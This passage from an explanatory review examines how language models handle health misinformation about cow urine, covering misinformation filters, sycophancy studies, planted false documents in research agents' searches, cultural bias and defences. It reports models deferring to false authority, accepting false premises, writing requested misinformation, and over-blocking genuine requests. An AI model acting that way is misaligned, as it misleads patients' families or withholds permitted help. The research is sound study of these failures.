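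A human check before removal would help a lot. Only one flagged video in 13 is a correction, so reviewers would mostly confirm that the filter was right, but they could keep the 60 corrections from being removed. Without that check, debunkers have to notice a removal and appeal it themselves, as Sharevski and colleagues' participants did.

### Changing the prompt

Instructions can also reduce wrongful flags. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning misinformation doesn't make a text misinformation, showed it examples, and asked it to reason step by step. This reduced the share of corrections it wrongly flagged from 10.2% to 4.2%. The share of misinformation it caught fell slightly, from 92.0% to 89.6%.

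Even this small fall matters when most of the videos promote the misinformation. With the 1,000 invented videos, the new prompt would save about 12 corrections but let through about 19 more promoting videos. That may well be worthwhile, particularly if the saved corrections are the persuasive ones.

Khan and colleagues are much more pessimistic about prompts. They conclude that prompt engineering alone can't give models cultural competence, and call for models trained on Indian languages. But their experiment only asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to find intensifiers, words such as "very" or "completely" that strengthen a claim. One prompt was formal, and the other was friendly, with a greeting and a thank-you. Each model did the task either directly or after practising on five transcripts. The researchers call the second condition "few-shot", which normally means showing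 a model worked examples, but their prompt contained no answers.

| Different intensifiers found | Formal | Friendly | Formal, after practice | Friendly, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 45 | 35 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

The friendly prompt more than doubled Gemini's intensifier count, from 21 to 45, and cut GPT-4o mini's by over two thirds. The paper describes some of these results incorrectly. It calls Gemini's increase a "marginal decrease", and it reports that DeepSeek used more intensifiers under the friendly prompt after practice, when it used fewer (9 against 16).

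The counts show that the output was unstable, but it's less clear that the tone caused this. The paper gives only one count per condition, and a model can produce a different list when given the same prompt again. Nobody made a correct list for comparison, so the 24 extra intensifiers in the list of 45 could be correct or mistaken. Finding the word "very" also requires no knowledge of India, and a friendly greeting wouldn't be expected to supply any.

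The prompts had another flaw that is directly relevant to stance. They described the whole collection as videos that "discuss misinformation about gomutra" and asked the models to explain how every intensifier contributes to misinformation. If a doctor says "there is absolutely no evidence for this", a model that follows these instructions has to explain how her "absolutely" helps mislead people.

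### Why the agreement scores were negative

Khan and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare the intensifiers found under different conditions. Kappa was −0.431 between formal and friendly prompts and −0.452 between prompts with and without practice. Neither value could have been positive, whatever the models did, but Khan and colleagues take the negative values to mean that the conditions led models to find systematically different words.

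To see why, sort the words into four groups:

- *a*: found under both the formal and the friendly prompts
- *b*: found only under the formal prompts
- *c*: found only under the friendly prompts
- *d*: found under neither

For a yes-or-no judgement like this, kappa works out as

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

The researchers compared only words that a model had found in at least one condition. Every condition was either formal or friendly, so no word could belong to the last group, and *d* was zero. That reduces the numerator to −2*bc*, which can't be above zero. Even two identical lists wouldn't score 1, because *b* and *c* would both be zero and the formula would give 0/0.

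Suppose the pool contains 60 words. The formal prompts found 40 and the friendly ones 35, with 15 in common, so *a* = 15, *b* = 25 and *c* = 20. Then

kappa = 2(0 − 500) / (40 × 25 + 35 × 20) = −1,000 / 1,700 ≈ −0.59

Now add 1,000 ordinary words from the transcripts, such as "cow" and "morning", that neither prompt picked out. The two lists of intensifiers are exactly the same as before, but *d* is now 1,000:

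kappa = 2(15,000 − 500) / (40 × 1,025 + 35 × 1,020) = 29,000 / 76,700 ≈ 0.38

The score has gone from strong disagreement to fair agreement because of words that nobody thought were intensifiers.

If the formal and friendly lists were equally long, the published kappa of −0.431 with *d* at zero means that 43% of each list was missing from the other, so the lists shared 57% of their words. That is a fair amount of overlap for a loosely defined task, and it gives little evidence that a friendly greeting made the models look for different things.

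The same problem affects comparisons between models, though less severely. When two of the three models are compared, *d* contains the words that only the third one found. DeepSeek found few words, so it could add little to *d* when the researchers compared Gemini with GPT-4o mini, and that pair had the lowest kappa, at −0.256. Gemini found many more, so it could add more to *d* when they compared GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek, and that pair had the highest, at 0.214. Some of the difference in kappa may therefore come from the model that was left out.

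### Men's and women's voices

The remaining finding concerns the speakers, 20 men and 13 women, whose gender one researcher judged from the videos.

| Uses per 1,000 words | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty words ("never", "permanent") | 5.64 | 0.67 |
| Universal words ("all", "completely") | 11.51 | 9.04 |
| "I" | 10.27 | 2.61 |
| "We" and "our" | 7.89 | 8.94 |
| Hyperbole ("immortal", "miracle") | 1.99 | 0 |

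On average, men used about three certainty words per 500 words of speech, and women used about one per 1,500. Khan and colleagues infer that a filter that relies on these words would catch promotion by men but miss promotion by women, who persuade more through warmth and a sense of shared experience. That would follow for such a filter, but the study didn't compare how well any model handled men's and women's videos.

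The differences are also uncertain. The paper reports no significance tests for them, and with only 13 women and 20 men, one or two emphatic speakers could shift an average substantially. The pronoun counts may partly reflect the translation. In parts of north India, people often say *hum*, the Hindi word for "we", when they mean "I", so GPT-4 would have had to translate it as one or the other.

The comparison also mixes promoters with debunkers. Debunkers have little reason to call a remedy a "miracle" or "permanent", so if women were more common among them, stance would explain some of the gap in the use of such words. Comparing only the men and women who promote the remedy would show whether gender makes any difference when stance is the same.

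## When the model itself is persuaded

A moderator can check a model's labels before acting on them, but the woman whose father has a tumour gets advice, which she may follow the same evening.

Her question can mislead a model in two different ways. Suppose she has read on WhatsApp, wrongly, that a government guideline recommends cow urine distillate for tumours, and she asks whether her father should follow it. A model that agrees because the guideline supposedly comes from a government has deferred to the source's authority. She might instead ask, "How much gomutra should my father take each day for his tumour?" This question cites no source but assumes that gomutra treats tumours, and a model that replies with a dose has accepted that assumption without being given any argument for it.

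Here, "persuaded" means only that a source or an assumption changes the model's answer when the medical evidence hasn't changed. Researchers often call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user or an authority at the expense of accuracy.

### An endorsement from a senior clinician

In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in January 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how 20 models respond to false medical claims. The claims came from real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, from health myths on Reddit, and from 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. The models judged each item once with a neutral prompt and ten more times with prompts that framed it using a logical fallacy. The abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief's *AI medical diagnoses may include fake health info*, gives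 the counts for the neutral prompts. The figure below for the invented cases is calculated from those counts by subtraction.

| Source of the false claim | Neutral prompts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 100,000 | 46.1% |
| Social media | 28,000 | 8.9% |
| Invented cases | 30,000 | 5.1% |
| All | 158,000 | 31.7% |

Only two of the ten fallacies raised the overall acceptance rate. An appeal to authority raised it from 31.7% to 34.6%, and a "slippery slope" warning about the consequences of ignoring the claim raised it to 33.9%. The other eight lowered the rate or made no significant difference. An appeal to popularity lowered it most, to 11.9%. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, quotes this appeal as "The following statement is supported by many people".

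Authority has a small effect, about three more accepted claims in every hundred, and part of it may come from how the researchers phrased the question. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers it "medically correct". A model that tends slightly to answer yes would reject the claim under the neutral prompt and accept it under the authority prompt. The researchers used several wordings of each prompt, so this problem may not apply to all of them.

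The drop for popularity probably occurs because models have learned to associate phrases like "everyone says so" with bad reasoning. If so, it may not extend to appeals that avoid such phrases. For example, a speaker in a cow-urine video who thanks the thousands of families who have written to him is appealing to popularity, but he doesn't use the stock wording found in lists of fallacies.

Discharge notes account for 92% of all the false claims that models accepted, so the overall rates mostly reflect that one source. HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that the appeal to authority raised acceptance for discharge notes and invented cases but made no material difference for social-media myths, such as the claim that rectal garlic boosts the immune system. Claims about cow urine resemble that myth much more than they resemble a line in a discharge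 note, so the lower social-media rate is probably a better guide to how often models accept them.

According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between sources doesn't establish this, because the sources contained different claims. A false discharge note told a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk, which sounds like something a nurse might say. The garlic claim would sound odd in any style. To separate the effects of style and content, the researchers would have needed to write the same claim in both styles.

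Acceptance of false claims depended far more on the model than on the fallacy. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the very small Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Models trained further on medical text did worse than general ones. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so the averages are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform.

### One false sentence in an exam question

The models in Omar's study were instructed to look for errors, unlike the daughter's chatbot. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to her situation by asking models 10,932 ordinary multiple-choice medical questions and adding a false sentence that supported one of the wrong options. The sentence presented the false claim as a plain fact, as something the patient believed, or as the content of an official document such as a clinical guideline.

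The researchers tested 11 configurations of 2026 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Their main measure is the share of correct answers that the false sentence turned into wrong ones:

flip rate = answers that changed from right to wrong / answers that were right at first

The average flip rate was 51.5%. For every 1,000 questions, the models answered about 711 correctly at first but later failed to answer about 366 of those correctly. They also corrected about 35 of their initial errors, leaving about 380 correct answers.

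| How the sentence presented the false claim | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| As an official document | 69.5% |
| As a plain fact | 65.2% |
| As the patient's belief | 18.5% |

Giving a claim official standing added only about four points over stating it plainly, but models accepted it much less often when it was presented as the patient's belief. They seem to accept a medical statement unless something gives them a reason to doubt it, such as the words "the patient thinks". A model would therefore probably be more sceptical if the daughter writes "my family believes gomutra shrinks tumours" than if she pastes in a promoter's confident paragraph.

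Each question appeared with only one of the three framings, so the table compares different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the framings on a smaller sample and found about the same overall flip rate. The patient in these questions is a character in an exam, and a model may be less swayed by a character's belief than by a user's.

A stronger objection is that exam candidates are supposed to take the text above a question as given. If the text mentions a hospital guideline with an unusual threshold, the examiner may want candidates to apply it. Clinicians who reviewed 89 of the altered questions judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of them. Some flips were therefore defensible, but probably too few to explain a flip rate of over 60%.

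When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true sentence supporting the right option along with a false one for each wrong option, the flip rate fell to 18.7%, so much of the effect came from showing the models only one side. A worried relative usually presents only one side too, because she is repeating what her family has told her.

Greater medical knowledge gave little protection. Without false sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting had the best accuracy (83.5%), but its flip rate was 65.0%. GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate (81.3%) and had a flip rate of 36.1%.

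The clinicians also reviewed 89 answers for harm. They judged that 38.2% were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. But the sample seems to overrepresent wrong answers, which made up 84% of it, compared with about 62% of the whole test.

Authority made a bigger difference in dental imaging. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) gave five models a wrong diagnosis, either alone or with a specialist's endorsement. The endorsement multiplied the odds of yielding by 2.92. For example, if a model yielded to the bare suggestion in 30 of 100 cases, it would yield in about 56 with the endorsement. With the endorsement, accuracy fell to 35.5%, while the models reported similar confidence in their right and wrong answers.

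The difference from *MedMisBench* may come from the kind of claim the expert endorsed. A specialist's diagnosis of a particular patient is real evidence, since the specialist has presumably examined the patient. A false statement about a drug threshold already reads like a textbook fact even without a source, so naming a guideline adds little.

### When deferring makes sense

A model that always ignored experts would be a bad adviser. Suppose a model answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly, physicians answer 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the model is right 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), and only the physician is right 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). When only one of them is right, it is the physician about four times out of five, so the model should usually defer.

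That reasoning fails when the model is more accurate than the physician, as it may now be on many exam questions. It also depends on a physician really having made the claim. Anyone can type "a physician told me" in a chat, and someone promoting a false claim has a strong incentive to do so.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested how much the rank of a cited person affects models' answers. They asked three models medical licensing questions and added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was right. All three models did worse as the rank rose. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B.

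Nobody had told the models how American doctors rank each other, so they must have learned it in training. The paper is less clear about how much accuracy each model lost. It says the models answered these questions correctly without a hint, which would make the starting accuracy 100%, but it also gives a starting accuracy of roughly 60%.

The researchers then examined what happened inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer is most likely at each layer. In Gemma, the hint made no measurable difference until layer 28, where the physician's answer suddenly became more likely than the correct one. Joswin and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity when there was no hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the classifiers' accuracy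 fell from over 90% to about 5% in the later layers.

They conclude that authority erases the correct answer from the model, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this result. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the classifiers that scored 5% were reliably detecting the hinted answer. The classifiers may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which would produce the same scores whether or not the correct answer was still represented elsewhere in the model.

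One of the paper's examples suggests that a model can still reason correctly when it is persuaded to choose a wrong answer. Asked about a diabetic man who had missed his insulin, Gemma reasoned correctly that his urine would be low in bicarbonate. It then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

### False papers and research agents

Research agents are AI products that search the web repeatedly and write a long report. They may find a false source that the user never mentioned. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created false documents for 100 research tasks and placed them among the search results that agents could use. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. No report reached the false conclusion without a false document in the search results, but 54.7% did when one was included.

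The researchers varied the supposed publisher and the style of the documents. Agents in the table had access to three false documents.

| Reports that adopted the false conclusion | Two open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-standing institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-standing institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-standing institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written like a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
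| Written like a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written like a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written like a social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that whether a source looks like a paper matters more than its institution's standing. That holds for the open-source agents, where the gap is 23.5 points between a paper and a post and 14.8 between high and low standing. For Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, standing matters more, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for format. Gemini almost entirely ignored low-standing institutions but adopted more than half of the false conclusions from high-standing ones. A user of that product would be fairly safe from false claims on an unknown wellness site but much less safe from a false report under a prestigious institution's name.

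When the researchers asked the three models behind the open-source agents to check these documents, all three identified every one as misleading. During a long research task, the same models often failed to apply that judgement. Agents adopted 40.5% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared at the start of the task, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report.

The test is harsh in one respect, because some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, and few web pages deny things nobody has heard of. A search about cow urine, by contrast, will find critics as well as promoters. But the promoters can cite real laboratory papers and patents, which look much more like the documents that persuaded models than like the posts that didn't.

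### A guide to local customs

In all the tests above, the authority is a doctor, a document or an institution. In *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), it is a cultural source. The researchers wrote 9,261 everyday situations from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The custom there is to put it aside and open it later, but the researchers told models that people open gifts immediately and asked what the host should do.

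They took a sample of 400 situations (200 for Qwen) and varied how the prompt presented the false custom. The table shows the share of answers that still followed the real custom.

| Presentation of the false custom | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| No source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
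| With the user's doubt added | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen looks fairly robust in the second row, but naming a guide removed that advantage entirely. Llama and Gemma answered correctly 58.8% and 68.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned the country but no custom, so they could usually identify the right custom but switched to a wrong answer when the prompt misled them.

Arif and colleagues tested whether the models still had the knowledge by blocking Llama and Gemma from reading the false sentence while they answered. On situations that the models had got right from the country alone, this restored the correct answer 88.9% of the time for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma. The researchers infer that models keep their knowledge but fail to weigh it against what the prompt states. This is a reasonable inference, but blocking the false sentence is much like never including it. The experiment therefore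 shows that the knowledge was available, but not that the models were using it while they read the false claim.

Giving way is also easier to defend here than on a medical question, because a guide to local customs is a suitable source on gifts. Customs vary within a country, and the guide may well be more accurate about a particular town than a small model is. The models tested were fairly small, and all the prompts were in English.

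None of these experiments tested a false medical claim attributed to a priest, a guru or a grandmother, and their results support different predictions about how a model would respond. The results for the guide to local customs suggest that models readily accept a cultural source about its own culture. But the low flip rate for patients' beliefs, and the drop in acceptance after "many people support this", suggest that "my guru says cow urine cures cancer" might make a model more suspicious. Greater suspicion seems more likely in a large current model, because "my guru says" resembles the kind of reasoning found in lists of fallacies.

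If that is right, an Ayurvedic physician with a doctorate could be a bigger problem than a guru, because his doctorate may persuade the model in addition to the devout viewers who trust his robes. Many of the people who vouch for cow urine in India, such as ministers and institute directors, also have institutional standing. The tests of clinical and institutional authority are therefore more relevant to cow urine than they first appear, although they don't measure the effect of religious standing.

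An experiment could separate the two by attributing the same false claim to a hospital doctor, an Ayurvedic physician, a temple priest and a grandmother, and also presenting it without a source. It should also include true claims from each person's field, such as ritual for the priest, to detect a model that rejects everything a particular source says.

### Questions that take the claim for granted

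"How much gomutra should my father take each day?" is a harder question for a model than "Does gomutra treat tumours?" because a reply can look helpful by giving a dose without addressing whether the treatment works.

In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) built a benchmark, ECHOMIST, to measure this. They read more than 26,000 conversations between people and chatbots, traced false claims through social media, and had GPT-4 write more questions in the same patterns. One real question was how far a person should live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation. The benchmark has 2,691 queries based on 216 false claims. Another model graded each reply from 1, for agreeing with the false claim, to 5, for correcting it fully. Its grades closely followed those of two people on a sample of 70.

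Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got the lowest grade on 57% of the questions with a hidden premise, GPT-4 on 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, on 25.8%. All of them did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true.

Ignorance explains only part of why Llama 3.1 70B agreed with hidden false premises in 57% of its replies. In a separate quiz that asked directly whether claims were true, it judged 81.8% of them correctly. If it had agreed only with premises it would have misjudged in the quiz, it would have done so in about 18% of its replies. The comparison is rough, because the quiz also contained true claims and some false claims appear in more questions than others. Even so, the model must often have agreed with false premises it could have rejected.

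Knowing the facts still helped. Most models agreed with more than 70% of the false premises that first circulated in 2025, after the period their training data covered, and smaller models did worse on claims they were less certain about. But the results show that a model that knows the facts won't necessarily mention them unless asked. Models did worst on questions that assumed the claim without stating it, agreeing with it about 60% of the time.

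The models in ECHOMIST are now old, but *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a more recent test, using over 1,100 real health questions from Reddit. Each question contained a false assumption that a clinician would want to address before answering. The researchers compared models' replies with clinicians' and found that models often answered the question as asked, even when they had detected the false assumption.

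A model might also fail by writing that cow urine has no proven effect on tumours and then, in the next paragraph, explaining how people usually take it. This gives the daughter a dose along with the correction. Sambara and colleagues want redirection, which means addressing the misconception and then turning to the patient's actual situation. A good reply would tell the daughter plainly that nobody has shown cow urine to treat cancer and that waiting could make the tumour harder to treat. It would then ask why the family is hesitating about surgery, since the real obstacle may be fear of the anaesthetic or the cost rather than a belief in cow urine.

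*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study of requests for false medical content, also found that models complied with requests they had the knowledge to recognise as flawed. A request to write something resembles a factual question even less than a request for a dose does, so the instruction to be helpful can more easily outweigh the model's knowledge.

A user's conviction doesn't always sway a model, at least when the myth is famous and the user states it openly. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) tested eleven well-known myths on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with one version of the prompts worded as a convinced believer would put them. Every model consistently rejected the myths, and medical experts rated the replies as accurate.

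Cow urine as a cancer cure is fairly famous too, and a strong current model would probably reject it if someone asserted it outright. The risk is greater when a practical question about doses includes a less familiar claim, such as one about cow urine and low bone density. The vaccine study also found that replies to the convinced believer were more complicated and harder to read. Claude Sonnet 4's replies scored at a reading level suited to academics. If the daughter can't understand an accurate answer, she is left with the certificate, which she can understand.

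### Dismissing traditional medicine too readily

A model could avoid every error described so far by rejecting anything that sounds traditional, and some tests suggest that models already lean towards biomedicine. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions based on African herbal medicine. When the prompt gave no cultural context, models persistently defaulted to Western treatments. Adding context reduced this tendency, but how much varied by model.

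Whether the default is a mistake depends on what the person wants to know. "Paracetamol" is a wrong answer for a student who asks which plant healers in a region use for fever, but it may be the best answer for a mother who asks what to give her feverish child, because doctors know the dose and the risks. A score that counts every Western answer as bias doesn't distinguish between these cases. The finding is useful because it shows which answers models give first, but a model would be right to recommend a tested drug over an untested herb for a sick child.

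*TreeProbe* (2026), a benchmark paper on Tibetan medicine, describes a different default, arguing that models fall back on biomedicine or traditional Chinese medicine when they lack knowledge of the Tibetan system. Answering a question about one medical system with concepts from another is an error, whatever anyone thinks of the treatments.

Cultural details can also lead a model to wrong answers without any false claim or respected source. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a detail such as Ramadan fasting in a patient's story would move models away from the correct diagnosis, and reports that such cues lowered accuracy. So if a model does worse after a verse of scripture, researchers can't assume that the scripture persuaded it. The verse may only have distracted it. Comparing the verse with an irrelevant cultural detail of the same length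 would help to separate persuasion from distraction.

Unwarranted dismissal of gomutra could take several forms. A model might answer a question about panchagavya in worship with a warning about bacteria, even though the person never mentioned drinking it. It might refuse to describe what the Ayurvedic texts prescribe, or treat a lack of good trials as proof that the distillate does nothing.

That last mistake could matter medically, because rifampicin, one of the antibiotics that the distillate boosted in the CIMAP experiments, is a standard drug for tuberculosis. Nobody has established whether the effect occurs in patients, but a man who takes both should tell his doctor. He may not do so if a model has dismissed the distillate as harmless nonsense or mocked him for drinking it.

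## What improves the results

A model can accept a promoter's claims too easily or reject traditional medicine too readily. These failures need opposite corrections, so fixing one can cause the other. Most of the fixes researchers have measured do this to some extent.

### Better instructions

Instructions help most when a model can do a task but has misunderstood it. When Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 that mentioning misinformation isn't the same as using it, its wrongful flags fell by more than half. Including ten annotated articles in the prompt helped the models in *BAIT* locate bias triggers, but the models still did it badly. A friendlier tone in the prompt changed which words models picked out of the cow-urine transcripts, but nobody showed that the new selections were better.

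Asking a model for a judgement before it acts can also help. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. A simulated user then asked each model to act on the notice, for example by sending the money. When the models first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7, harmful actions fell by 15 percentage points on average.

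The models still acted on many notices they distrusted. Depending on the model, they carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests after rating the notice 3 or lower. A chatbot might likewise tell the woman whose father has a tumour that a promoter's claims look doubtful, and then include gomutra in the diet plan she asked for.

### Warnings and training against manipulation

Kanaan and colleagues also tested a short warning about misinformation. The table shows how often each model acted on false notices and on matching genuine ones.

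| | False, no warning | False, warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

For every 100 notices of each kind, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions by Gemini but also 41 legitimate ones, even though Gemini looks safest in the second column. The warning worked better on Gemma 2 27B, where it would prevent 20 harmful actions and 7 legitimate ones. Longer messages that added examples of misleading text worked no better than the plain warning.

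A model can give lower credibility ratings without getting better at judging credibility. In a related experiment, Gemma 2 27B rated stories written by other models 0.19 points less credible after reading a message unrelated to misinformation. But its ratings of genuine public guidance fell further, by 0.30 points, so it became worse at telling the two apart.

Training had larger effects. The researchers trained two models to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages. Llama's rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, and the model still completed 97% of genuine requests. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 87% to 16%, but the model completed only 84% of genuine requests, down from 98%.

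Those figures come from tests in which the model rated the message first. Without that step, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of the attacks and the trained Gemma on 44%. Llama's results also varied so much between training runs that the benefit without the rating step is uncertain.

None of these notices invoked scripture or a community, so the training might not help with cultural appeals. If someone repeated the training with false claims about cow urine, the genuine examples would need to include ordinary questions, such as ones about panchagavya in worship. Otherwise, the model might learn to refuse any request that mentions cows.

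### Models trained on Indian languages

Khan and colleagues argue that their cow-urine study makes a persuasive case for regionally trained models, but they didn't test any. They accept that models trained only on Indian languages may perform differently. Using the speakers' original mix of Hindi and English would at least avoid losing cues in translation. *Through the Prism of Culture*, which re-ran its case studies in local languages such as Marathi, also calls for more regional training data.

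Other studies suggest that language is only part of the problem. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) gave models a choice between a principled reply and one that merely agreed with the user. It used 50 prompts, each written in English, translated literally into Hindi, and adapted in Hindi to Indian life. The published percentages imply that Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B chose the agreeable reply 0 times in English, once in literal Hindi and 8 times in adapted Hindi.

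The cultural rewriting seems to have mattered more than the language. However, this result comes from one small model designed for coding, and the estimated effect of the rewriting, 14 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26. The rewriting may also have made the model more likely to give the agreeable reply for reasons unrelated to culture. Across the four models tested, the gap between English and adapted Hindi was widest on requests for advice, such as a daughter asking about her father's treatment, and reached 20 to 25 points in two of the models.

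More regional training text might also repeat facts that models can already state when asked directly. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India checked stories that six models had written in English and 13 Indian languages. The models misrepresented Indian cultures more in the Indian languages and for lesser-known regions, yet answered direct questions about the same sorts of customs surprisingly well. Training models to apply such facts seems as necessary as adding new ones.

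"Indian" is also a very broad category for a model. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked models about customs that differ across five regions without saying which region it meant. Random choice would pick each region about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's custom 25% to 29% of the time and, in most cases, West India's only 13% to 18%. The paper attributes this partly to Hindi's dominance in Indian-language web text. A new model trained mainly on Hindi could worsen the imbalance and might do little for a family in Gujarat, in the west.

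### A scoring framework tried in Bangla

In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a single accuracy score doesn't account for culture or harm. They first tested small models, which can run offline, on 286 transcripts of mental-health videos. The transcripts were originally in English, and native speakers corrected a software translation into Bangla. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached an F1 of 0.64 in Bangla but only 0.42 in English, so these results don't show that Bangla itself is the obstacle. Translated English is also weak evidence of how Bangla speakers talk about health.

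The framework then scores each video from 0 to 3 on six dimensions: accuracy, misleading framing, potential harm, cultural and linguistic sensitivity, quality of communication, and how well the model handled the video. It gives each dimension a weight:

weight = (1 − H) / sum of (1 − H) over all six dimensions

H measures how evenly the scores are spread across the videos, and equals 1 when every video has the same score. A dimension therefore counts for more when videos differ on it. The last step compares each video with the best and worst combinations of scores:

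closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

A value near 1 means that the video is probably accurate, and one near 0 means high risk.

In a trial on six videos, Farid and colleagues' framework gave cultural and linguistic sensitivity a weight of only 2.0% and harm only 3.4%. These low weights are strange because the framework was designed around those concerns, but they follow from its formula, which would give cultural sensitivity no weight if every video in a collection insulted its audience equally.

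A video claiming that vaccines cause autism got the worst scores for misleading framing and harm, but the framework rated it only a "moderate" risk, with a closeness of 0.31. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the video's academic vocabulary, which Phi-4 handled well. But the published scores show that the video gained more from its accuracy score of 2 out of 3 than from Phi-4's performance, and a framework can't correct for an accuracy score that is too generous.

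The calculation also seems to treat more harm as better. A video about vitamins had the best score on every dimension, including the lowest harm, so its distance from the best combination should be zero. The published distance is 0.0052, which is what the formula gives if harm is scored in the wrong direction. The mistake barely affects these six ratings because harm has little weight, but it would matter if somebody raised the weight.

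An accurate video about recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder was rated high risk because Phi-4 couldn't extract any claims from it. Farid and colleagues defend this as a safeguard, since a high rating sends the video to an expert. That works if an expert watches it, but a platform that removed high-risk videos automatically would delete this one and keep the vaccine video. The six dimensions would be more useful as a checklist, with each score reported separately.

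### Safety filters and web searches

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tests two defences against people who ask models to write misinformation. Its dataset, GlobalLies, contains 440 requests for articles about false claims, in eight languages that include Urdu and Nepali but not Hindi. The paper also swaps in names from 195 countries to see whether models protect some places better than others.

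In English, Llama 3.3 70B wrote false articles about the United States 65.6% of the time and about Eswatini 83.3% of the time. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower score on the United Nations' Human Development Index. The correlation was −0.355, so development accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries. There was no significant link in Urdu or Nepali. Compliance also varied by language, and GPT-4o often complied with every request in Urdu.

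A safety filter is a separate model that checks a request before the main model answers. Llama Guard 3 flagged these shares of the false requests:

| Urdu | Arabic | English | Nepali | Farsi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 46.7% | 42.6% | 42.2% | 31.9% | 9.1% |

Llama Guard 3 did very badly in Igbo, but better in Urdu than in English. These results show only what the filter missed, because Khan, Dogan and colleagues didn't test it on requests for true articles. It beat its predecessors mainly because it had a new category for defamation, which wouldn't obviously help with false cures such as cow urine, because they don't defame anyone.

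The other defence, retrieval, searches the web before the model writes. The system collected five documents and used a model to judge whether they supported or contradicted the requested article. This cut the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones. One likely reason is that the system had only two labels, "factual" and "non-factual". A third label for documents that don't settle the question might prevent some of these mistakes.

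Retrieval often worked best when the search was in the language of the region concerned. For gomutra, that suggests searching in Hindi. But many Hindi pages may come from promoters, so the system would still have to look specifically for trials in patients.

### Human review

Munir and colleagues propose a five-step routine for labelling appeals:

1. A model that applies many labels, such as GPT-5, marks up the transcripts.
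2. Software flags the kinds of label that have proved unreliable.
3. People decide whether the flagged labels are right.
4. The researchers revise the prompt or the definitions.
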